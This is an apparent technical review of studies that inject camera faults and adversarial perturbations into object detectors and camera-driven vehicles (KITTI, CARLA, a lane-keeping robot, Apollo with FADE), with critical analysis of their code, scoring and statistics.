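Each of the six detectors had to have public code or a public trained model, take only camera images as input, date from 2016 or later, and output boxes in KITTI's format. Four of them use a single camera. FastBox was designed for speed. SqueezeDet is small and energy-efficient, SqueezeDet+ uses a more powerful version of the same network, and ResNet50 is another SqueezeDet variant, built around the network of that name. Because these last three share one basic design, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated detectors.

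DSGN and Disp R-CNN use a stereo camera, a pair of cameras mounted side by side. A nearby car's position differs more between the two images than a distant car's, so the detectors can estimate distance from the shift. Both detectors produce two-dimensional boxes in the image and three-dimensional boxes on the road, with a separate AP for each type of box.

Ceccarelli and Secci retrained the four single-camera detectors until they scored about as well as in their original papers. They kept 480 labelled images out of training and applied every fault to them. Retraining the stereo detectors would have taken too much computing, so they used the published models and 500 images. For all six detectors they scored only cars, with the required overlap of 70%, so the results don't cover pedestrians or cyclists, who are smaller and easier for a scratch or a raindrop to hide.

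In the tests of stereo detectors, only one camera of the pair was corrupted. That is realistic for a stone chip or a failed image signal processor. Rain, ice and condensation would normally reach both lenses, so the stereo scores for these faults are probably too favourable.

### What the faults did to the scores

The table gives AP in percent, first on clean images and then under some of the faults. For overlays, it gives AP with the most harmful picture. The last two columns give AP at the mildest and strongest settings for chromatic aberration.

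| Detector | Clean | Broken lens | Dirt | Rain | Fringes, mild | Fringes, strong with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 86.6 | 68 | 78 | 38 | 23.0 | 0.8 |
| SqueezeDet | 86.5 | 69 | 74 | 33 | 42.2 | 5.0 |
| SqueezeDet+ | 88.8 | 72 | 78 | 41 | 52.8 | 13.5 |
| ResNet50 | 87.9 | 60 | 78 | 21 | 56.4 | 6.9 |
| DSGN, flat | 89.7 | 87 | 88 | 81 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| DSGN, 3D | 70.8 | 64 | 66 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
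| Disp R-CNN, flat | 89.9 | 81 | 89 | 71 | 79.8 | 37.6 |
| Disp R-CNN, 3D | 57.9 | 48 | 53 | 27 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

Dead pixels and banding did the least damage. The largest loss from either was about 4 points, when ResNet50 fell from 88% to 84%. The small effect of dead pixels is unsurprising, because the fault blackens only 500 scattered pixels out of roughly 465,000 in a KITTI image, or about one in a thousand. Banding at an opacity of 0.02 changes a colour value by at most 5 steps out of 255. If the campaign used the opacities in the example code, the detectors tolerated stripes that a person might overlook.

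Blur was much worse. When it was applied in squares of 10 by 10 pixels, no detector scored above 60%, although a person can still make out the vehicles. Large changes in brightness also lowered the scores drastically, even when only one of a stereo detector's two cameras had the fault. Ice and condensation could severely affect every detector, depending on how much of the image they covered. Flare reduced FastBox from 87% to 60% and SqueezeDet+ from 89% to 57%, but lowered the stereo detectors' scores by at most 13 points. Ceccarelli and Secci suggest that the intact second camera partly made up for the flare.

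Removing the colours to imitate a missing Bayer filter pushed the single-camera detectors below 10%. DSGN lost only 3 points on flat boxes and 19 on 3D boxes, and Disp R-CNN could not run.

The most striking result is the effect of chromatic aberration on distance. DSGN still scored 58% on flat boxes under the mildest setting, but its 3D score fell from 70.8% to about 1%. The geometry of stereo vision makes this plausible. The distance $Z$ of an object follows from

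$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $d$ is its shift between the two images in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras, about 0.54 metres in KITTI, and $f$ the focal length, about 721 pixels. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* takes 28 metres as the average distance of a KITTI car and 3.88 metres as its length. At 28 metres, the shift is about 14 pixels. A 3D box of exactly the right size fails the 70% overlap test if it lies 0.7 metres too far back, and a matching error of a third of a pixel is enough to put it there.

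The script in *Python Image Failures* creates colour fringes by enlarging the green part of the image by 1.8% and the blue part by 4.4%, while the red part keeps its size. At 300 pixels from the centre, this moves green outwards by about 5 pixels and blue by about 13. If only one of the two stereo images has these fringes, a detector can recognise a car and still place it many metres from its true position. The script's strength is adjustable, and the paper does not give the strengths used for its two levels, so these figures are only a rough guide to the shifts in the images DSGN received.

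The paper also doesn't tie either level to a real lens. A later benchmark, LensCorruptions, tests classification and detection with aberrations from 100 real lens prescriptions, according to *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026). A prescription specifies the shape, material and spacing of the glass elements. This makes LensCorruptions a better basis for judging whether such fringes impair detectors in practice.

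### Where the code measures something else

The results for missing demosaicing are the least reliable. All four single-camera detectors scored exactly 0%, and DSGN crashed. The code splits each pixel into a two-by-two cell with one blue, one red and two green pixels, which doubles the width and height of the image. Ceccarelli and Secci say some detectors could not process these images because of their larger size.

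In fact, even a perfect detector could score zero here. If it finds a car in the doubled image and reports the box in that image's coordinates, the box is twice as wide and twice as high as the one in the answer key, so it has four times the area $A$. The two boxes can share at most the smaller area, which gives

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{A}{4A} = 0.25$$

This is far below the required 0.7. The boxes may not overlap at all, because the car's position has doubled as well. Measuring the fault itself would require halving the reported coordinates or, better, keeping the image at its original size, since a real raw image is no larger than the finished picture.

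The example script includes a disabled line that would shrink the picture to its original size. According to a comment in Italian, shrinking gives a greenish picture in which the separate coloured pixels are no longer visible, which is not quite the intended effect. Leaving the picture enlarged is sensible for a demonstration, but in a detector test it mixes a camera fault with a file of the wrong size. Disp R-CNN, the only detector to get through this test, kept 89.5% on 2D boxes and lost about 15 points on 3D boxes.

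The results for the missing Bayer filter are similarly suspect. To convert a colour image to grey, a program multiplies red, green and blue by 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140 and adds up the results. The paper mentions the multiplication but not the addition, without which the image would be dark and greenish. The example scripts produce grey images, but in a format without the usual three colour channels, which could explain why Disp R-CNN failed to run. The other detectors' very low scores may therefore reflect the lost colours, an unexpected format, or an image much darker than intended.

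The noise is also unusual. Ordinary Gaussian noise with a spread of 5 would change most colour values by only a few steps out of 255, yet Ceccarelli and Secci describe this setting as an "excessive disturbance". The example script may explain why. It draws a Gaussian random number for each colour value, cuts off the decimals, multiplies the result by the colour value and adds the product to the original. Draws between −1 and 1 therefore change nothing. With a spread of 0.2, the weakest setting, the script alters on average less than one colour value per KITTI picture. With a spread of 1, it alters about 32% of the values, and most of these either double or drop to zero. Doubled values above 255 start again from 0, so a bright spot can turn dark. If the campaign used this code, the detectors received images with scattered large errors rather than fine grain.

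Loss of sharpness has a milder version of the same problem. At a factor of 1, the image library returns the original, and at 0 it returns a slightly smoothed copy. Factors below 0 push the image past the smoothed copy and reverse fine details, so a thin bright line on the road becomes a dark one. At −5, the reversed details are also five times as strong as the original ones. FastBox and SqueezeDet still scored at least 70% on such pictures, as did both stereo detectors on flat boxes, but these scores don't measure how the detectors would cope with an ISP that has only stopped sharpening.

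### How finely the scores can be read

In one case, a single black line down the middle of one camera's image raised the 3D score of Disp R-CNN from 57.9% to 63.1%. The gain is almost certainly an artefact, because the line covers part of the scene and adds no information about any car.

The scoring formula may explain the gain. The tool that scored this detector probably used KITTI's old eleven-level formula, in which each level is worth up to 9.09 points. Suppose the detector normally finds a handful of cars too few to reach the next level, and with the line it finds just enough. If precision at that level is 58%, the score would rise by 58/11, or about 5.3 points, which is the whole gain.

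A 5-point difference in Disp R-CNN's 3D scores means very little. Its average score was 58% on clean images, 57% with dirt and 56% with a broken lens, so these averages provide no evidence of harm. Scores close to zero are also unreliable. Under chromatic aberration, the detector's 3D score rose from 2.5% to 9.1% as the fringes became stronger.

The single-camera detectors give steadier results. The best of all 130 settings exceeded the clean score by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the detector, and some gain of this size is expected from the best of so many. The 4 points that ResNet50 lost to dead pixels and to banding are well above that gain, so the loss is probably real, though small.

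The choice of overlay matters far more than these fluctuations. With five pictures of rain, ResNet50's score ranged from 21% to 87%. The mildest picture lowered it by about 1 point and the worst by 67. Its average under rain was 67%, but would be about 78.5% without the worst picture. Its averages for a broken lens and for dirt were 82% and 86%. The gap between its highest and lowest rain scores was thus several times the gap between its averages for rain and dirt.

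One reason is the position of each overlay, which was the same in all the test images. In a forward-facing camera, most cars appear in a band around the horizon, so a scratch across that band can hide many of them, while the same scratch in the sky hides none. None of the 36 pictures of dirt lowered a single-camera detector below 74%, but another picture of dirt presumably could. These pictures and the five of rain are too few to show that detectors tolerate dirt but not rain in general. "Rain" also meant something different in the openpilot tests, which used streaks rather than drops on the glass. The scratches and most of the dirt came from a supplier of visual effects, and real ones may look different in camera images.

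### Training on altered images

Developers often use data augmentation, altering training images so that a network learns to handle variety. A detector that has seen many dark and bright versions of the same street may cope better with a faulty camera shutter. Ceccarelli and Secci looked for signs of this effect in their results.

The six detectors offered little basis for comparing how training augmentations affect robustness to camera faults. FastBox was trained with random changes in brightness and contrast, along with flipped, resized and cropped images. The other three single-camera detectors were trained with only cropping and flipping, and the stereo detectors with only flipping. Flipping images does not prepare a detector for a scratched lens. Only the brightness faults clearly matched an augmentation, and FastBox was slightly more robust to them than the other single-camera detectors.

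Ceccarelli and Secci conclude that this is too little to show whether augmentation helps. The comparison is weaker still because FastBox has a different design from the other three and trained on 7,001 images, while they trained on 3,741. Either difference could explain a slight advantage. A fair test would train the same network twice on the same images, once with the augmentation and once without, and then apply faults that the training did not include. Otherwise the network may only have learned to recognise cars behind the scratches it has seen.

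The detectors' collapse on colourless images may also reflect their training. None of the six had trained with altered colours. The driving network in the same study had, and it completed most of its runs with the colours removed. But the driving network performs a different task on different images, and the doubts about the file format apply only to the detectors.

In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, the Florence group (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023) turned to classifiers, simpler networks that give a whole picture one label and do not have to locate anything. A doctoral thesis by Atif on traffic sign recognition compares training the classifier on altered images with adding a component that detects camera failures. The added component gave better results than training on altered images alone, but it reduced the system's availability from 100%,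 presumably because the system gives no answer when the component reports a failure. Skipping an occasional picture is less acceptable for a detector that the brakes depend on than for a sign reader, particularly if the fault is a crack that will be there in every frame.

### Tests of newer detectors

Detectors have changed a lot since 2022, and several 2026 studies tested recent ones on damaged images. Most of these studies use COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, instead of KITTI. They report mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over many kinds of object and, usually, over several overlap thresholds.

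In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four newer detectors still lost accuracy steadily as image corruption became more severe. Three were recent versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process the image in a single pass, and the fourth was RT-DETR, which uses the transformer architecture known from language models. Corruptions designed to test robustness generally did more harm than distortions that imitate ordinary losses of picture quality. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured the decline of the same four detectors separately for each type of degradation, which is closer to the Florence approach of testing one fault at a time. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), the models trained on COCO were most robust to changes in brightness and mild blur.

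*Robust Onion* (Pathak, 2026) tested detectors that find objects named in a text prompt on coarsely pixelated COCO images. The smallest YOLO-World model fell from 37.5 to 5.3 mAP and the largest from 47.5 to 12.6, so they kept 14% and 27% of their accuracy. Models that did better on clean images generally also did better on damaged ones. Transformer-based detectors were more robust than convolutional detectors such as YOLO-World, unless the convolutional ones had received additional training.

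Transformers are not always the safer choice, however. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin and Das (2026) trained several detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. DETR, the transformer in the comparison, had the lowest robustness score. The two studies used different image damage, images and training, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. Transformers often need a lot of varied training data, so training only on clear daytime scenes may suit them badly.

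Mahin and Das also compared each detector's confidence with how often it was right, and found the closest match in the YOLO models. AP depends on the order of the confidence values and not on their size, so it largely fails to measure this match. A close match could be valuable when a camera is damaged, because the car could slow down when the detector's confidence drops, but would get no warning if the detector stayed confident behind a cracked lens.

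These scores can't be compared directly with those from Florence, because the images, faults and measures all differ. A direct comparison would take little work, since Ceccarelli and Secci published their altered KITTI images and the code. Anyone who repeats the test with a current detector would need to keep the 480 images out of its training data and restore the original image size for the demosaicing fault.

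## The same failures in vehicles that steer by camera

A detector's score does not directly show whether a car would crash, so Ceccarelli and Secci also injected their faults into a simulated car that drives by camera alone. The car uses Learning by Cheating, the CARLA network that predicts five waypoints at a time and steers by them. The simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and at every step their code alters the image before the network receives it. A scratch on the lens therefore stays in view for the whole drive, and the car has no lidar or second camera to make up for it.

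This network normally drives well. *Learning by Cheating* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports that it completed every route of the original CARLA benchmark in a town and weather that were absent from its training data. Its training images had included blur, Gaussian noise, altered colours and missing pixels, so it had already been trained on milder forms of several faults.

### 150 drives for each fault

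The drives took place in the simulator's second town, where the network had not trained, among 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. For each fault setting, 50 drives went straight ahead, 50 included one turn, and 50 were free navigation, with longer routes and several turns. Each group of 50 was split between a clear noon, a wet and cloudy noon, and heavy rain at sunset. Every drive used the same random seed, so traffic started from the same positions with and without the fault.

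A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without hitting anything, within the time the trip would take at an average of 10 km/h. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced the simulator and this benchmark, gives the average free-navigation route in the town as 360 metres, which would allow 130 seconds. The original benchmark logged collisions but let the car continue, so these success rates come from a stricter test than the perfect score reported for the network.

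*On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Secci and Ceccarelli, 2020) first described the campaign as having 31 fault settings, 4,800 runs and about 160 hours of simulated driving. The extended version covers 17 settings plus the golden runs, for a total of 2,700 runs (18 × 150) and about 80 hours. Both versions give the same collision counts for the golden runs, a single dead pixel and banding, so the extended version probably reports a selection of the same runs.

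The 2020 paper lists the percentage of runs with a collision for the best and worst settings in each weather. Converted into counts, some of its results are:

| Fault | Clear noon (51 runs) | Wet, cloudy noon (51) | Heavy rain (48) | All (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One dead pixel | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Banding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Noise with a spread of 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 51 |
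| Blur, 12 by 12 pixels | 24 | 32 | 29 | 85 |
| Black image | 48 | 48 | 45 | 141 |
| White image | 50 | 49 | 46 | 145 |

In the extended version, the network did worst with black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Training on blurred and noisy images evidently did not protect it from strong blur and noise.

The faults rank differently here than they did for the detectors. Chromatic aberration, which ruined several detectors' scores, is not among the five faults with the most collisions in any weather. Colourless pictures, on which the single-camera detectors failed, led to only 2 collisions at the wet, cloudy noon and 2 in heavy rain. One possible reason is that a driving network can miss a parked car entirely and still steer past it. The faults may also have differed in strength between the two experiments.

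Most of the collisions happened in turns. On straight roads, some runs succeeded even with a completely black image. The network still received the speed and the route command, and the car kept going straight, which is enough if nothing is in the way. Testing only on straight roads would therefore understate the danger of losing the camera image.

Weather changed the effect of some faults. One setting multiplies all pixel values by 2.5, so any value above 102 becomes the maximum, 255. It led to collisions in 35 of 51 runs at clear noon, but in at most 30 of 99 runs in the two darker conditions, where fewer pixels reach the maximum.

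### Collisions and timeouts

As in AVFI, cars that stop also lower the success rate, so it ranks the faults differently from the collision count. Suppose one fault leads to 30 successes and 20 collisions in 50 runs, and another leads to 20 successes, 10 collisions and 20 timeouts. The first fault is less harmful by success rate but more harmful by collision count.

Something similar probably happened with one of the broken lenses and one of the ice pictures. Secci and Ceccarelli name both among the worst faults overall, yet neither is among the five with the most collisions in any weather. Many of the failed runs with these two faults were presumably timeouts, which typically occurred when the car had braked hard to avoid another vehicle and the network then failed to continue the drive.

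Secci and Ceccarelli regard timeouts as safe failures and do not analyse them further. That is reasonable for a car that stops at the roadside, but a car that stops in its lane for no reason can be hit from behind, an accident listed in openpilot's hazard analysis. A timeout also doesn't show whether the car stood still, crept along or drove in circles.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, show that counting only one type of failure can mislead. They trained a small network called DAVE-2 to control steering and throttle in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They tested each fault in 50 runs per simulator, using ten roads and five fault strengths. They counted road departures separately from runs that exceeded the 200-second limit. With increased colour saturation in Donkey Car, the car never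 left the road but ran out of time in 27 of the 50 runs, so the fault would have seemed harmless if they had counted only road departures. Artificial snow in Udacity caused 35 road departures and no timeouts.

The same snow caused only 2 failures in Donkey Car. With 50 runs in each simulator, the difference between 35 failures and 2 is too large to be due to chance. Each simulator had its own images and its own trained copy of the network, so a ranking from one simulator may not hold in another.

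### What 50 runs can show

If the car completes 45 of 50 drives under some fault, the observed success rate $\hat{p}$ is 90%. Another 50 comparable drives would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

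$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95%. With $\hat{p} = 0.9$ and $n = 50$, it runs from about 79% to 96%. A fault with 41 successes has an interval from 69% to 90%. The two ranges overlap widely, so 50 runs per fault do not establish that the second fault is worse.

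Using the same seeds allows a sharper comparison, run by run. If the car completes all 50 drives without the fault and 45 with it, the fault has changed five outcomes, all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five went in the same direction would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 6.25\%$$

This just misses the customary limit of 5%. With six changes in the same direction, the chance would be 3.1%.

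Across all 150 runs, the 5 collisions with one dead pixel and the 6 with banding do not differ significantly from the 4 without a fault. In an unpaired test, a fault would need about 13 collisions to differ significantly at the 5% level. Blur, strong noise and black or white images led to far more. Secci and Ceccarelli call the network's robustness to banding a positive surprise, but the data are also consistent with banding doubling the risk of a collision.

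Chance matters even more when the runs are split by weather. At the wet, cloudy noon, there were 2 collisions without any fault, 3 with a single dead pixel and 1 with a grid of 1,000 dead pixels. Random variation explains these numbers just as well as Secci and Ceccarelli's suggestion that dead pixels confuse the network less against a cloudy sky.

The same applies to one of the ice pictures, which had 3 collisions in 51 runs at clear noon and 22 in 99 in the other weather conditions. Chance would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred comparisons, but with 31 settings, one such case is not very surprising. The effect of brightness at clear noon is much too large to explain this way.

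### Small changes to the image

The extended version uses 200 dead pixels out of 61,440 (0.3%) as an example of a small fault that can mislead the driving network. The 2020 paper makes the same claim for 50 dead pixels, less than 0.1%. Its collision counts give little support to this claim. There was 1 collision in 51 runs with 50 dead pixels at clear noon, and 1 in 48 runs with 200 dead pixels in heavy rain, both the same as without a fault.

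The general point still holds, because the share of altered pixels doesn't show where they are or how the network uses them. Feedback also matters, because small, steady steering errors add up, while the network can correct a single large error on the next frame.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) found both patterns on a real Volkswagen Passat steered by a network modelled on DAVE-2. They first altered 3,840 recorded images and measured how much the steering commands changed. They then altered the live camera images while the car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. For each fault, they started with the strongest of five severities and tried weaker ones only after a failure.

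A high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes smooth areas, barely changed the steering on the recordings, with a mean squared error of 0.10, but the car collided after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops produced an error of up to 1.88, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. Histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values, reached an error of 1.30, and the car also completed the route.

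The study's 119 drives on the car covered dozens of camera and lidar faults, with roughly one drive per fault and severity. One success in one run gives a Wilson interval from 21% to 100%, so the study can't reliably rank individual faults. It does show that a mild error on recordings can precede a real failure.

### Attacks on the same driving network

Piazzesi and colleagues also used Learning by Cheating for their attacks, with a harder benchmark called NoCrash. In each of two towns, they chose one scenario with a single right turn and one with several turns and crossings. They ran each of the four scenarios 30 times in varying weather, for a total of 120 runs per attack. They also counted the red lights the car ignored, which is useful because a car can run a red light and still arrive undamaged.

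| Attack | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| Spatial Transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 120 | 0 | None reached |

HopSkipJump starts with a large disturbance and shrinks it as long as the network's output stays changed. NewtonFool uses the network's internal values to lower its confidence in the original output. The Basic Iterative Method, which adds small, optimised pixel changes, made the car turn right off the road at the start of every run.

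Results differed widely between scenarios. Under HopSkipJump, the car completed 27 of 30 runs with a single right turn in the town where the network had trained, as many as without the attack. With several turns in the other town, it completed 4 runs, compared with 15 without the attack. The waypoints kept changing direction, and the car often steered too little in curves. That scenario also accounted for 13 of the 19 collisions in the golden runs, so the network was already unreliable there without an attack.

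The result for Spatial Transformation is suspicious because the car drove as well as before, even though the settings allowed rotations of up to 160° and shifts of up to 80% of the picture. Turning the camera nearly upside down should have a dramatic effect. The attack was designed for classifiers and searches for a transformation that changes the predicted class, but this network predicts waypoints instead of classes. The attack may therefore have left most pictures nearly unchanged. Without a record of the rotations it applied, the result is not evidence that the network tolerates a loose camera.

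Piazzesi and colleagues tested each type of fault inside the network with only five runs in each of four scenarios. When they replaced one random intermediate value with a number between −1,000 and 1,000, 4 of 20 runs succeeded. With a range of ±10,000, none did. When they replaced one random weight instead, 16 of 20 runs succeeded with either range. That equals the 80% success rate of the golden runs, but the interval for 16 of 20 extends from 58% to 92%, so the tests could have missed a considerable drop. The researchers suggest that a single weight matters less because the network has so many and does not use all of them for every input.

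### A lane-keeping robot and its performance index

Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) moved from a simulator to a 1:10 scale model car in *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*. The car's only sensor for driving is a colour camera. An 18-layer neural network, ResNet-18, turns each picture into a steering value between −1 and 1 and keeps the car between two lines on a laboratory floor. The group injected blur, rain, a cracked lens, speckle noise and chromatic aberration, each at a slight, medium and extreme level.

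They wanted one number for the harm done by each fault, so that a monitoring program could later recognise a fault and look up how dangerous it is. The calculation combines two tests:

1. For the open-loop value, they drove the robot once without a fault and recorded the pictures. They then altered the recording and calculated the root mean square difference between the new steering values and the original ones.
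2. For the closed-loop value, they drove the robot with the fault and calculated the root mean square distance between its path and the path without a fault.

They divided the values from each test by the largest one, so that the worst fault scores 1 in each. The performance index is a weighted average of the two scores, again divided by its largest value:

$$\text{PI} = \frac{b\,P_{\text{open}} + (1-b)\,P_{\text{closed}}}{\max\left[\,b\,P_{\text{open}} + (1-b)\,P_{\text{closed}}\right]}$$

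Despite the name, a higher index means worse performance. The scores from the two tests were:

| Fault | Open loop: slight | Medium | Extreme | Closed loop: slight | Medium | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Rain | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crack | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Speckle noise | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
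| Chromatic aberration | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Slight chromatic aberration differs most in rank between the two tests, with the second-highest open-loop score and the lowest closed-loop score of all 15 settings. The rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

It would be tempting to take this as more evidence that recorded images are a poor guide to driving. The closed-loop scores are too uncertain for that. The robot had no external tracking system, so the group estimated its path from its own motion sensors. This involves integrating the measured acceleration twice, and errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.05 m/s², for instance, becomes

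$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 6^2 = 0.9 \text{ metres}$$

after six seconds. Khound and colleagues therefore used only about the first six seconds of each drive, a small part of the track, and each score comes from a single test. For four of the five faults, the extreme level produced a smaller deviation than the medium one, which could easily be measurement error. Several drives without any fault would have shown how far apart two normal paths appear with these sensors.

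Because of these errors, Khound and colleagues set $b$ to 0.75, which gives the open-loop test three quarters of the weight. They suggest 0.25 once the path measurements are accurate, because the closed-loop test should then dominate. Changing $b$ from 0.75 to 0.25 with the same measurements lowers the index for slight chromatic aberration from 0.89 to 0.39 and moves it from fifth to twelfth among the 15 settings.

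The index also depends on which faults are in the test. The worst fault in the set gets an index of 1, whether it made the robot drift slightly or leave its lane. If the group added a black image that caused twice the combined deviation of the current worst fault, the index of every existing fault would halve, although the robot would drive no better under any of them. A monitoring program that decides when to stop the car would need a physical limit, such as a minimum distance from the wheels to the edge of the lane.

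## Camera faults in a vehicle that also has lidar: FADE and Apollo

The Florence driving network and the laboratory robot steered using only a camera. Driving systems such as Waymo and Baidu's Apollo combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances by laser. If mud hides a parked van from the camera, the lidar can still detect it, so a camera fault should do less harm in such a vehicle. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how well Apollo tolerates camera and lidar faults. Their tool, FADE, injects these faults in a simulator and searches for settings that make the car drive dangerously. They then replayed some of the failures on a real car.

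### How Apollo combines the two sensors

A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their reflections. A reflection that returns after about 200 nanoseconds comes from something 30 metres away, because light travels 60 metres in that time. Measurements in many directions form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on the surrounding surfaces. Lidar works in the dark and measures position and shape well, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

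In *Characterizing Perception Module Performance and Robustness in Production-Scale Autonomous Driving System*, Toschi, Sanic and colleagues describe how Apollo 3.5, an early version, merges camera and lidar data. One neural network puts three-dimensional boxes around the obstacles in the camera image, and another finds obstacles in the lidar point cloud. The fusion component pairs boxes whose centres are close together, merges them and updates its estimate of each obstacle's position and speed. Engineers choose one main sensor, and each new measurement from it triggers a fusion step. The component discards data from the other sensors if they are too old by then. Lane markings bypass the fusion component because they come from the camera alone.

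Toschi and colleagues tested this version on recorded road scenes. They made the camera images brighter or increased their contrast. In a separate test, they deleted a quarter or half of the lidar points, or shifted the points by random errors of about 10 centimetres. Fusion reduced the effect of both kinds of noise, but lidar noise lowered the accuracy of the fused result more than camera noise did. They attribute this to the lidar's wider view, which lets it detect more obstacles than the camera. Fusion did not protect lane detection, and its accuracy fell below 45% when they raised the contrast by a factor of 2.5.

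### Sixteen camera faults and a pixel under a raindrop

FADE has 16 fault models for the camera and eight for the lidar. Tian and colleagues call a fault active if the sensor is damaged or malfunctioning, and passive if something in the surroundings interferes with a working sensor. A cracked lens is an active fault and a raindrop is a passive one. This division roughly follows the one between the two ISO standards.

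The seven active camera faults are deflection (the camera points in the wrong direction), displacement (it has moved), internal dirt, a broken lens, a change in lens brightness, blur, and internal scatter (colour noise from a malfunctioning image processor). The nine passive faults are lens occlusion (for example, by a plastic bag), external scatter (from spots of mud), dust, raindrops, snow grains, mist, ice, overexposure, and a shift in white balance.

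FADE lists camera faults part by part, as Ceccarelli and Secci do, but it adds a camera knocked out of position by a bumpy road and leaves out dead pixels, banding, chromatic aberration and missing demosaicing. It also has no model for a camera that stops delivering frames.

The paper sets out the raindrop model in full. It draws slanted streaks across the picture, each with a random starting point, length and angle. Every pixel then receives the brightness

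$$I_r = (1-L)\,I_e + L\,\bigl(t\,I_e + (1-t)\,N\bigr)$$

where $I_e$ is the clean brightness, $L$ is 1 on a streak and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the transparency of the streak, and $N$ is random noise that imitates the distortion by the water. For a pixel with a brightness of 120 on a streak with a transparency of 0.6 and a noise value of 10, this gives

$$0.6 \times 120 + 0.4 \times 10 = 76$$

Outside the streak, the pixel stays at 120. The blending works as in the Florence overlays, with an opacity of 0.4 and random noise in place of a picture of a drop. The noise averages zero, so the streaks mostly darken the image.

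In the printed formula, $L$ is a sum over all the streaks, so it equals 2 where two of them cross. The same pixel would then fall to $-120 + 2 \times 76 = 32$, and a third streak would push it below zero. The program presumably limits the value somewhere.

### How FADE searches for harmful settings

The search combines differential testing, which compares two versions of a system on the same input, with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over several generations. For each fault, it goes through these steps:

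1. FADE generates a traffic scenario on a highway, a city street or an intersection. Other vehicles and pedestrians must start within range of the car's sensors, share a stretch of road with the car at some point, and move at realistic speeds.
2. Apollo drives the scenario without a fault. FADE keeps the scenario only if this drive is safe.
3. FADE creates four versions of the fault with random settings, and Apollo drives the same scenario with each of them.
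4. FADE compares each drive with the fault-free one, records any violations and scores the version.
5. The best versions become the parents of new ones, which Apollo then drives with as well. The search stops when the top four stay the same for three generations in a row.

A drive is safe if it contains none of four violations:

- **Collision:** the car hits any object.
- **Blocking others:** the car obstructs a vehicle or pedestrian that moved normally in the fault-free drive.
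- **Traffic-rule breach:** the car exceeds the speed limit or runs a red light.
- **Destination not reached:** by the end of the scenario, the car has not arrived where the fault-free car did.

The published counts treat all four alike, so a needless stop weighs as much as a collision. Tian and colleagues leave the severity of the violations to future work. Their counts are therefore stricter than those of Secci and Ceccarelli, who regarded a timeout as a safe failure, but a high count doesn't necessarily mean many crashes.

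In the genetic algorithm, the settings of a fault, such as the length and transparency of the rain streaks, play the part of genes. FADE mixes the settings of two parents in about 60% of cases and changes one setting at random in about 70%. Two scores determine which versions become parents. The first is the added risk of a collision,

$$R = T_{\text{clean}} - T_{\text{fault}}$$

where $T$ is the shortest estimated time to a collision at any moment of the drive. If the fault-free car was never less than 4 seconds from hitting something and the faulty one came within 1.5 seconds, $R$ is 2.5 seconds. The second score adds up the distances between the two cars at every time step:

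$$D = \sum_{t} \sqrt{(x^{\text{fault}}_t - x^{\text{clean}}_t)^2 + (y^{\text{fault}}_t - y^{\text{clean}}_t)^2}$$

FADE favours versions that no other version beats on both scores.

The second score is much higher when the faulty car stops than when it swerves. If the faulty car stops at once while the fault-free one drives on at 10 metres per second, the two are 100 metres apart on average over the next 20 seconds. A car that drifts 2 metres to the side and keeps going is 2 metres away at each step. The search may therefore favour faults that stop the car, and a stopped car would count as failing to reach its destination.

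The first score has a problem too, because the printed formula for the time to a collision divides by the difference in acceleration between the two vehicles. This difference is zero when both keep a constant speed, so the program must handle that common case in some other way. Neither weakness can create a false violation, because FADE checks the four violations separately, but both could send the search in a less useful direction.

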